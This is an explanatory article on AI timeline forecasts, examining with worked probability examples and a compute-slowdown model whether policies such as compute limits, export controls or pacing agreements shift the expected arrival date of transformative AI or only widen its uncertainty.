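# Can policy change when transformative AI is forecast to arrive, or only how uncertain the date is?

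## What a timeline forecast states and which policies could change it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. A timeline forecast estimates when it will arrive, or when AI will reach a more precisely defined earlier stage. Forecasters use expert surveys, prediction markets, and models that extrapolate trends in computing power and AI capabilities. Governments and companies can slow AI development by limiting computing power, controlling chip exports, or agreeing with one another to hold back. Such a policy could push the expected arrival date later. It could also leave the expected date roughly unchanged and only make it harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance whether the policy will be adopted, how long it will last, or how well it will work.

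### A date with a range around it

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the dates when AI might reach a given milestone. Its median and spread summarise it fairly well. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI has reached the milestone. The spread is usually measured as the time between the 10th percentile (the date by which the chance is 10%) and the 90th.

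The AI Futures Project is a small research group that forecasts AI progress. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each author's dates for a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Spread |
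| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |

The three medians lie within 26 months of each other, but the widest spread is about thirteen times the narrowest. Forecasters who share a model and an office can roughly agree on the median and still disagree widely about how late the milestone might arrive. The distributions are also skewed toward later dates. Lifland's median is two and a half years after the 10th percentile and almost 41 years before the 90th, because the milestone could arrive much later than the median but not much earlier.

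With that shape, the most likely year falls before the median, and readers often confuse the two. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues named the group's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), after the most likely year. They later added a note explaining that their medians had been somewhat later.

Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about technical quantities. One is how the time horizon will grow. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It has grown by repeated doublings, and forecasters disagree about whether each doubling gets easier than the last. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined this parameter in the AI Futures Project's model as it stood early in 2026. According to its research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in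 ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other forecasting methods, so its forecasts depend less on the time horizon.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the ranges in the table include no uncertainty about policy. Even without it, a spread of 43 years remains.

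### Why forecasters use narrower milestones

"Transformative AI" is poorly suited to direct forecasting because two people can accept the same definition and still have different events in mind. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have defined the term more concretely as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or as the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. Wording alone can move a median forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

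Part of that gap comes from real differences between the events being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when measurable social change begins. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread much faster, but a forecaster still has to choose which of these events to forecast.

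The AI Futures Project picks the first, and it replaces the broad terms with milestones that an observer could in principle check. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attaches a test to each:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** If the AI appeared in a present-day company, the company could remove every human coder and go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. It may spend 5% of its compute on this.
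- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Besides coding, the AI needs "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its taste has to match that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher.
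- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** In almost every kind of mental work, the AI equals or beats the best human specialists. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

The first two milestones include compute budgets because an AI that needed every chip the company owns to replace its coders would not be a practical replacement. TED-AI comes closest to what people mean by transformative AI, but its forecast is the least reliable of the three. The model tracks skill at AI research, and its developers call the translation from that skill to general ability very rough.

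### What goes into AI progress

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Developers use training compute to build models and experiment compute to try out ideas, mostly at smaller scale, and learn which are worth using. Both uses affect when transformative AI arrives. The other inputs are labour, which AI now supplies alongside human researchers and engineers, and the algorithms and data that their research improves.

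Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers therefore combine the two in one quantity, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives as

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute.

If a company trains its new model with four times as much compute as the last one, and its methods have become three times as efficient, then effective compute has grown twelvefold. The new model is as capable as one trained with twelve times the last model's compute and the old methods.

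How much each factor contributes is very uncertain. Compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, according to Whitfill and colleagues, as cited in the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. For software efficiency, Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and published estimates for pre-training alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, software supplies about 65% of the yearly doublings of effective compute at the best guess, 36% at the low end of the interval and 76% at the high end. A policy that froze training compute and changed nothing else would remove the rest, which could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds of the doublings.

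Limiting compute growth would also affect software progress, because software progress comes from experiments, and experiments need chips. Some improvements also pay off more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older kind of network. The transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at one level of training compute and 26-fold at a level thirty times higher. If much of the measured software progress depends on scale in this way, some of it would disappear along with compute growth. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI is wary of relying heavily on them.

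The inputs also affect one another. In the AI Futures Model, coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. What it learns raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute and yields more capable AI. That AI then does more of the coding and eventually chooses more of the experiments. As AI labour becomes abundant, additional coding helps less and less, and experiment compute becomes the bottleneck.

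### Three families of policy

**Compute governance** acts directly on the compute used for training and experiments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case that compute is the input governments can most easily control. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, regulators can count chips and the operations they perform, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of the supply chain. The tools range from mandatory reporting of large training runs and an international chip registry to caps enforced by physical limits on how many chips can work together. The paper lists "changing the overall pace of AI progress" as one use of compute governance. It also notes that better algorithms and hardware erode any fixed limit, and that limits give developers a reason to evade them.

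**Export controls** act on the same input, but only for some countries. A government bans sales of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to a rival country. Total world compute may hardly change, and developers in the country imposing the controls may even end up with more.

**Agreements and cooperation** affect how developers choose to use the compute and labour they have. Companies might agree among themselves, or states might sign a treaty, to moderate when anyone develops AI above a given capability level, which people in the field now call pacing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate of advance, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Cooperation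 could well bring transformative AI sooner if countries pooled their chips, for example in a joint international AI project, which Sastry and colleagues also discuss.

None of these families controls algorithms directly. Sastry and colleagues describe algorithms, data and trained models as inherently difficult to control because people can easily copy and share them. A government can slow the improvement of algorithms by restricting compute for experiments, or developers can agree to stop certain research, but nobody can restrict an idea that is already public.

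### Where the forecasts stand

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (dated 10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the author. These timelines are considerably shorter than the group's August timelines.

The largest single reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on eleven weeks of work with internal performance data, compute and staffing figures, employee surveys and interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone.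 In the runs of their model that match that figure, the median for SAR is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

This is a lot to infer from one report, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the direction of the update but not its full size. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

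All of these forecasts assume no slowdown. Lifland and colleagues attach the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" to the 2027 date, and in the same post they urge companies and governments to bring such a slowdown about. Using these forecasts as evidence that policy cannot change the date would be circular, because they assume the policy does not happen. A forecast that accounts for policy also needs the probability of a slowdown and the length of the delay if one occurs. Sarma and colleagues complain more generally that an official can learn little from a bare probability about whether any particular action would shift it, and they ask forecasters to state how timelines change under different policies.

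The no-slowdown condition excludes only new slowing. The compute trends that the models extrapolate already include any effect of existing chip export rules, so a no-slowdown forecast still describes a world with some policy in place.

### Two views of what policy can do

On one view, competition and technical momentum leave policy little room. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue and there would be no means of enforcement to stop them. In September, Amodei called for companies to moderate the pace, which is a more modest aim than stopping. Statements by some Chinese experts support the worry. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of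 China's national advisory committee on AI, rejected the American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

The opposing view is that a government can delay frontier models by tracking and withholding chips, because training such a model requires a great many chips. The historical record partly supports this, since models' time horizons and compute both grew about three to four times a year. In 2024 and 2025, however, time horizons grew faster while compute costs rose no faster than before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

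Those two findings show that progress can speed up without extra growth in training compute. They don't show that it would continue at the same speed if compute stopped growing or shrank, so they support the first view less than they seem to. The AI assistance that METR credits with most of the acceleration also runs on chips, as do the experiments it helps carry out. The first view also combines a technical claim, that progress would continue under a restriction, with a political one, that no restriction will be adopted and hold. Either could be true without the other. If only the political claim is true, a compute limit would slow progress but nobody will impose a lasting one, so the no-slowdown forecast is close to the overall forecast for political rather than technical reasons.

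## When a policy moves the median and when it moves only the spread

Let T0 be the date on which the milestone would arrive with no slowdown, and let D be the delay that a policy causes. The actual arrival date is then

T = T0 + D.

A no-slowdown forecast, such as the one Lifland and colleagues made in November, is a distribution for T0, the date transformative AI would arrive without a policy slowdown. An overall forecast is a distribution for T, which is T0 plus D, the delay caused by policy. D is zero if nobody adopts a policy and negative if a policy brings AI sooner. Comparing the distributions for T0 and T shows whether a policy moves the median or only the spread.

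### Five invented policies

Suppose the no-slowdown forecast is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a median 36 months from now and a standard deviation of 18 months. The standard deviation is another measure of spread. About two thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the median, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, or 46 months here.

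These numbers and the policies below are illustrations, not estimates. A real forecast would be skewed toward later dates, and this one implies a 2% chance that the milestone has already arrived, but its arithmetic is easy to check. All figures are in months.

| Policy | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No policy | 36 | 36 | 18 | 12.9 | 59.1 |
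| (a) A certain delay of 12 months | 48 | 48 | 18 | 24.9 | 71.1 |
| (b) A 20% chance of a 12-month delay | 38.3 | 38.4 | 18.6 | 14.6 | 62.3 |
| (c) A 20% chance of a 120-month delay | 41.7 | 60 | 51.3 | 15.3 | 156 |
| (d) An even chance of 6 months faster or slower | 36 | 36 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 60.3 |
| (e) Half the pace throughout | 72 | 72 | 36 | 25.9 | 118.1 |

Case (a) moves only the median, case (d) changes only the spread, and case (b) changes both slightly. The long shot in case (c) nearly triples the standard deviation but moves the median by less than six months. Halving the pace doubles both the median time to arrival and the standard deviation.

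For the uncertain cases, we take a weighted average of two curves. Let F(t) be the chance that T0 falls within t months. Under policy (b), the chance of arrival within t months is 0.8 × F(t) + 0.2 × F(t − 12), because the policy has a 20% chance of delaying the milestone by a year. The new median is the value of t at which this sum reaches one half.

### Short delays move the median by their average

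Policy (b) has a mean delay of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months, and it moves the median by 2.3. The two numbers are close for a general reason. Over a distance that is short compared with the spread, F is nearly a straight line, so

F(t − D) ≈ F(t) − f(t) × D,

where f(t), the probability density, is the steepness of F at t. Averaging over all the values D might take replaces D with its mean, and the result is approximately F(t − mean delay). The overall forecast near its median is therefore just the no-slowdown forecast moved back by the mean delay.

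The median date can move by more than the median delay. In case (b), the median delay is zero because the policy probably won't happen, but the median date still moves. The same happens in a calculation based on real forecasts. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Oscar added a random delay with a mean of about 8 months and a median of about 4 months to the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown dates, and the median date moved by 7 to 9 months.

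The straight-line approximation moves every percentile by the same amount, which would leave the spread unchanged. Taking the curvature of F into account gives

shift ≈ mean delay − ½ × (f′/f) × variance of the delay,

where f′ is the slope of the density and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Before the peak of the bell curve the density is rising, so early percentiles move by less than the mean delay. After the peak it is falling, so late ones move by more. In case (b) the 10th percentile moves 1.7 months and the 90th moves 3.3. At the peak itself the slope is zero and the correction disappears, which is why the rule works so well for the median of a normal distribution. In a forecast skewed toward later dates, the density is already falling at the median. The median then moves by slightly more than the mean delay, and even a gamble like (d), with a mean delay of zero,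 pushes it slightly later.

### Unlikely long delays hit a limit

Policy (c) delays arrival by 24 months on average, but it moves the median by only 5.7 months. A ten-year delay is far too long for the straight-line approximation to hold.

Suppose a policy has a probability p, below one half, of causing a delay, and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose also that this probability is the same whatever T0 is. The futures without a delay alone contribute (1 − p) × F(t) to the chance of arrival by month t. The total must reach one half no later than this part does, so the median can't be later than the month at which

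F(t) = 0.5 / (1 − p).

With p at 20%, the right-hand side is 0.625, so the median can move no further than the 62.5th percentile of the no-slowdown forecast, which is month 41.7. Policy (c) moves it that far because a ten-year delay pushes nearly all the delayed futures past month 41.7. A fifty-year delay or a permanent ban would move the median no further.

In the invented forecast, the median can shift by at most 2.5 months when p is 10%, 10.2 months when p is 30%, and 17.4 months when p is 40%. Once p reaches 50%, the shift has no upper limit. If the chance of a 120-month delay rises from 45% to 55%, the median moves from month 60 to month 132. Two forecasters who differ by ten percentage points on how likely a treaty is could publish medians six years apart while agreeing about everything else.

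How far the limit lies from the original median depends on the shape of the forecast. A 44% chance of a very long delay could move the median as late as the 90th percentile of the no-slowdown forecast. In the August forecasts for Automated Coder by Lifland and colleagues, that percentile is 29 months after the median for Kokotajlo and 21 years after it for Halstead.

The same limit appears in robust statistics. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) considers data from a standard normal distribution in which an unknown process has replaced a fraction ε of the observations with arbitrary values. This can shift the median by at most b, where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = ½ and Φ is the standard normal distribution's equivalent of F. Replacing ε with p gives the limit above, measured in standard deviations. The mean has no such limit, because a tiny fraction of sufficiently extreme values can move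 it any distance.

Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case error of this kind among all estimates that shift along with the data (reported in Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, 2001). This is useful when the extreme values are mistakes. But in a timeline forecast with a small chance of a long pause, the extreme values are the effect of the policy, and the median is the summary that responds to them least. By Loh's formula for small contaminations, each of the first few percentage points of probability for a ten-year delay moves the median of the invented forecast by about a week. Each one moves the mean by 1.2 months.

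### What an uncertain policy adds to the spread

The law of total variance separates the uncertainty about policy from the rest. It divides the variance of the arrival date into two parts:

Var(T) = average variance within each policy outcome + variance between the outcomes' means.

In case (c) there is an 80% chance of no delay, with a mean date of 36 months, and a 20% chance of delay, with a mean of 156 months. Within each outcome the date has the original variance, 18² = 324. The variance between the two means is 0.8 × 0.2 × 120² = 2,304, so the total is 2,628 and the standard deviation is 51.3 months. Uncertainty about the policy accounts for 88% of the variance. In case (b) the variance between the means is only 0.8 × 0.2 × 12² = 23, or 7% of the total.

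A policy that has probability p of being adopted and would cause a delay of fixed length L adds p(1 − p)L² to the variance of the arrival date. A delay ten times as long therefore adds a hundred times the variance. For a given delay, the added variance is greatest when p is 50% and falls to zero as adoption becomes certain. A 12-month delay adds the same variance at 80% as at 20%, but the median is month 45.7 at 80% and month 38.3 at 20%. As adoption goes from unlikely to certain, the median keeps moving later, while the spread first grows and then shrinks back to its size without the policy.

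Moderate uncertainty about policy barely widens an already wide forecast, because variances add up rather than standard deviations. A policy with a 20% chance of adoption would have to cause a delay of nearly 21 months to raise the standard deviation of the invented forecast by a tenth. The same policy would have a larger proportional effect on a forecast as narrow as Kokotajlo's in August, and hardly any on one as wide as Lifland's.

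Even when a policy is certain to be adopted, the length of the delay can be uncertain. Suppose a government has already passed a law, and developers are equally likely to find a way around it, so that nothing changes, or to be held back for 24 months. The mean delay is 12 months and the median moves to month 48, as in case (a). But the uncertainty about the law's effect adds 144 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation from 18 to 21.6 months.

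### Why the mean, the median and the 90th percentile disagree

Policy (c) moves the 10th percentile by 2.4 months, the median by 5.7, the mean by 24 and the 90th percentile by 97. These figures all describe the same curve, so someone could accurately cite the median shift to argue that the policy hardly matters, or the 90th percentile shift to argue that it changes everything.

The median is the date by which half of the probability has accumulated, so it does not depend on how far beyond it the late outcomes lie. Each month of delay raises the mean in proportion to its probability. The 90th percentile changes abruptly when the chance of a long delay passes 10%. If a 120-month delay has a probability of 5%, the 90th percentile is month 65, only 6 months later than with no policy. If the probability is 15%, the 90th percentile is month 148.

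A small chance of a very long pause can therefore have little effect even on the usual measure of spread, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. At a 5% chance, the median and that range change little, but the standard deviation rises from 18 to about 32 months. Anyone who reports that a policy "barely widens the forecast" should say which measure they used.

For many decisions the useful figure is the chance of arrival by a fixed date. In the invented forecast with no slowdown, AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within 36 months. That chance falls to 45% under policy (b), 40% under (c) and 25% under (a). Policy (d) leaves it at 50% but raises the chance of arrival within the first year from 9% to 10%. Someone worried about being unprepared might care more about that increase than about the unchanged median.

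Long tails of this kind appear in published forecasts. In *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, regulation accounts for much of the probability that AI will take more than three years to spread through the economy. That period begins only after the arrival date, but the reasoning about the tail is the same.

### When the delay depends on the date

So far, D has had the same distribution whether T0 is early or late. Oscar also assumes this, but gives two reasons to doubt it. If AI takes longer to arrive, governments have more time to understand it and pass strong laws, which makes long delays more likely when T0 is late. If AI is coming very soon, events look more frightening and the case for slowing down is more pressing, which makes long delays more likely when T0 is early. Oscar expects the first effect to be larger. That seems plausible for legislation, which takes time,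 but less clearly so for a voluntary pause, which a few companies could start within weeks.

A version of policy (b) shows how much this matters. In each row below, the overall chance of a 12-month delay is 20%, so the mean delay is always 2.4 months. The rows differ only in which futures are delayed. The figures are again illustrative and are in months.

| When the delay happens | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 10th to 90th |
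| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently of T0 | 14.6 | 38.3 | 62.3 | 47.7 |
| Only in the slowest fifth of futures | 12.9 | 36 | 71.1 | 58.1 |
| Only in the fastest fifth | 22.3 | 36 | 59.1 | 36.8 |
| Only in the middle fifth | 12.9 | 44.4 | 59.1 | 46.1 |

A delay confined to the slowest futures widens the range by a year, and one confined to the fastest futures narrows it by nine months. Neither moves the median. In the last row, the delay falls on the middle of the forecast and moves the median by more than eight months, but this case is artificial because no government could aim a policy that way.

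The general rule comes from finance. *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative* (Tasche, 2000) shows how a percentile of a weighted sum of random quantities, such as the returns in a portfolio, changes as the weight on one of them grows. The rate of change is the expected value of that quantity, given that the whole sum lies exactly at that percentile. Applied to T0 + D, this means that a short delay moves the median by the mean delay in those futures where AI would otherwise have arrived around the median date. If the delay is independent of T0, that is the overall mean delay. If not, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely the policy is in a future where AI is on course for the median date, which may be quite different from its overall likelihood.

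For the spread, correlation adds a term to the variance:

Var(T) = Var(T0) + Var(D) + 2 × Cov(T0, D).

The covariance is positive when longer delays go with later dates and negative when they go with earlier ones. If it is negative enough, the policy reduces the total variance.

Case (e), halving the pace, is an extreme example of positive correlation. Every future takes twice as long, so the delay equals T0, which is 13 months at the 10th percentile and 59 at the 90th. A policy that multiplies the remaining time therefore moves the median and widens the spread in the same proportion, even when its adoption and strength are certain. If the halving has only a 20% chance of happening, the median moves by 3.6 months and the 90th percentile by 17.

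Whether a slowdown multiplies the time or adds to it depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a restriction halves the pace of progress for 24 months, after which progress returns to its normal speed. Developers do 12 months' worth of work in those 24 months. In every future where T0 was at least 12 months away, which is 91% of them, the restriction adds exactly 12 months, so the result is nearly case (a). This assumes that developers don't speed up afterwards with chips and ideas saved up during the restriction. The halving is an invented figure, and how much a real restriction slows progress at each stage is an empirical question.

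### How an enforced schedule could narrow the spread

Most of the policies above leave the spread the same or make it wider. A government could also try to fix the date directly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

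Suppose an agreement forbids reaching the milestone before month 60, everyone obeys, and developers who are ready by then go ahead as soon as the ban ends. The delay is 60 − T0 if T0 is earlier than month 60, and zero otherwise. It is longest in the futures where AI would have come soonest, so its covariance with T0 is strongly negative. In the invented forecast, 91% of the probability moves to month 60. The median, the 10th percentile and the 90th percentile all become 60, and the standard deviation falls from 18 months to about 3 because a date people chose replaces most of the uncertainty about technology.

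That result requires everyone to be sure that the schedule will hold. If it has only a 20% chance of holding and otherwise has no effect, the median is 41.7 months. A 20% chance of a ten-year delay gives the same median, because both policies push practically all the affected futures past that point. The standard deviation rises slightly, to 19.0 months, although the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile shrinks from 46 to 45 months. With these numbers, the schedule reduces the standard deviation only if its chance of holding is above about 49%.

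Whether a policy moves the median or the spread depends on how likely it is to be adopted, how long a delay it causes, whether it adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies the time remaining, and whether anyone knows if it brings the date forward or pushes it back. A long delay mostly affects the spread if it is unlikely, but moves the median a long way if it is probable. A restriction that lasts until the milestone arrives changes both the median and the spread.

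## What slower compute growth does to arrival dates

The halved pace in the invented policies was arbitrary. To replace it with an estimate, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI would improve if developers' compute grew more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work this out for the time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon.

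### From compute to time horizon

The model starts from two trends. The first is growth in AI models' time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure by timing experts on software and machine-learning tasks and giving the same tasks to AI models. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. The second trend is growth in OpenAI's compute for research and development, which includes both training and experiments. It grew at a roughly steady rate over the same years.

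The model uses these symbols:

- Y is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- C is training compute, in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- E is experiment compute, in the same unit.
- A is the algorithmic multiplier, which converts training compute into effective compute.
- t is time, in years.

The time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = h(A × C).

The function h can have any smooth shape for now. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

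dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The constant λ describes how much adding experiment compute helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both are positive.

"Growth" below means the rate at which a quantity's logarithm rises. By this measure, something that quadruples every year grows twice as fast as something that doubles. Rewriting the equation for Y in terms of growth gives

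growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when a developer adds 1% more training compute and keeps the same methods.

Dividing the equation for algorithms by A shows that the growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ rises faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until A^β catches up. If it rises more slowly, progress slows down. Either way it settles at

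growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment gets halfway within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been, so they ignore the transition. They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, R = C + E. Then C, E and R all grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R.

Since Y and R both grew steadily in the past, γ must have been constant. That is only possible if h is a power law, Y ∝ (A × C)^γ. If the power law continues, the ratio between the two growth rates stays fixed:

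future growth of Y = (past growth of Y / past growth of R) × future growth of R.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values imply that the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute, which fits the historical record, in which the two have grown at nearly the same rate. They also imply that training and experiment compute are about equally important, so a policy that halved the growth of training compute but didn't change the growth of experiment compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 26%.

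### Why later milestones slip further

Suppose compute used to quadruple every year and now only doubles. It doubles once a year instead of twice, so the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven. Suppose also that the best AI today has a time horizon of ten hours. A work-month is about 167 hours, roughly four doublings away, and a work-year is between seven and eight doublings away. The table gives the months until an AI reaches each horizon.

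| Milestone | No slowdown | Growth halves now | Growth halves in month 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-month tasks | 28 | 57 | 33 |
| One-year tasks | 54 | 107 | 83 |

If the slowdown begins in two years, it delays AI's ability to do one-month tasks by about four months and one-year tasks by 30 months. When the slowdown begins, AI is nearly able to do one-month tasks and has only a few months' progress left to make at the slower pace. For one-year tasks, more than half of the progress still remains.

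In general, if growth falls to a fraction k of its former rate in month s, a milestone that would have arrived later than that, in month T0, arrives in month

T = s + (T0 − s) / k.

A slowdown in compute growth doesn't delay milestones reached before it begins. In the invented forecast with a median of 36 months, halving compute growth in month 24 leaves the 10th percentile at month 13 but moves the median to month 48 and the 90th percentile from month 59 to month 94. A slowdown that begins some way into the future therefore mostly stretches the late half of a forecast, and it moves the median only if the median falls after the slowdown starts.

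### A test on two families of models

Researchers can test the power law by plotting log time horizon against log training compute for models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the law holds, the plot should be a straight line with slope γ.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that the developer trained with nearly identical methods. The researchers ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906).

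The points level off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. The ratio of training data to model size therefore varies between models, which affects how efficiently each one used its compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training performance. This raised R² to 0.949.

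The fit is good over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and the choice between the two fits greatly affects the forecast.

The test also covers only half of the model. The methods within each family are fixed, so it can't show whether better methods come from experiment compute. The evidence that they do is mostly indirect. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from time horizons and training compute that algorithms have improved 3.5-fold a year. This agrees with an earlier study, but the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

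### OpenAI's compute plans

Whitfill and colleagues turned the model into dates using OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the price of computation would keep falling as it had since 2018, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute roughly follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

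Slower compute growth delays 50% reliability on one-week tasks by about two years relative to the old trend. For one-month tasks, it delays 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033 and 80% reliability by seven years. AI reaches 80% reliability on a task later than 50%, so more of the required progress happens after compute growth has slowed.

On the old trend, AI would reach one-month tasks about 14 months after one-week tasks. The projection adds about two years to that gap, which implies that the time horizon is by then growing at a little over a third of its former rate. This fraction is rough because the dates are given in whole years.

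If returns to compute diminish, as the better-fitting curve suggests, the forecast delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Each further gain then needs more compute than the last, so more of the work remains when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues call their main results a lower bound for this case. The extra five years come from a modest bend in a line fitted to 30 points, which is a good reason not to rely on any single date.

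OpenAI has since raised its spending plans several times. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By July the figure had reportedly risen to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). A presentation from the same month reportedly put compute and infrastructure spending for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Stan notes that the two categories may differ, so part of the increase may only reflect a change of definition.

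Even the largest plan implies some slowing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, about 2.2 times as much as a year earlier. If that growth continued, spending from 2026 to 2030 would total about $1.2 trillion. The February target of $600 billion implies steady growth of 1.86 times a year, and the July plan of $856 billion implies 2.03 times. On a logarithmic scale, those are 79% and 90% of the old growth rate.

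That is a much milder slowdown than the one in the projection, but the totals don't show growth from year to year. OpenAI could reach $856 billion by building very fast until 2028 and then hardly growing, which would delay later milestones much more than steady growth would. The totals presumably also include compute for serving customers, which the model leaves out.

### What AI researchers do to the model

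In the main version of the model, only experiment compute improves algorithms, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, makes no difference. The model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an increasing rate without additional chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their forecasts hold only until such a feedback loop begins.

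Another version of the model adds labour, making algorithmic progress depend on E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is the weight on labour, about 0.67 at OpenAI. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff was growing slowly compared with compute.

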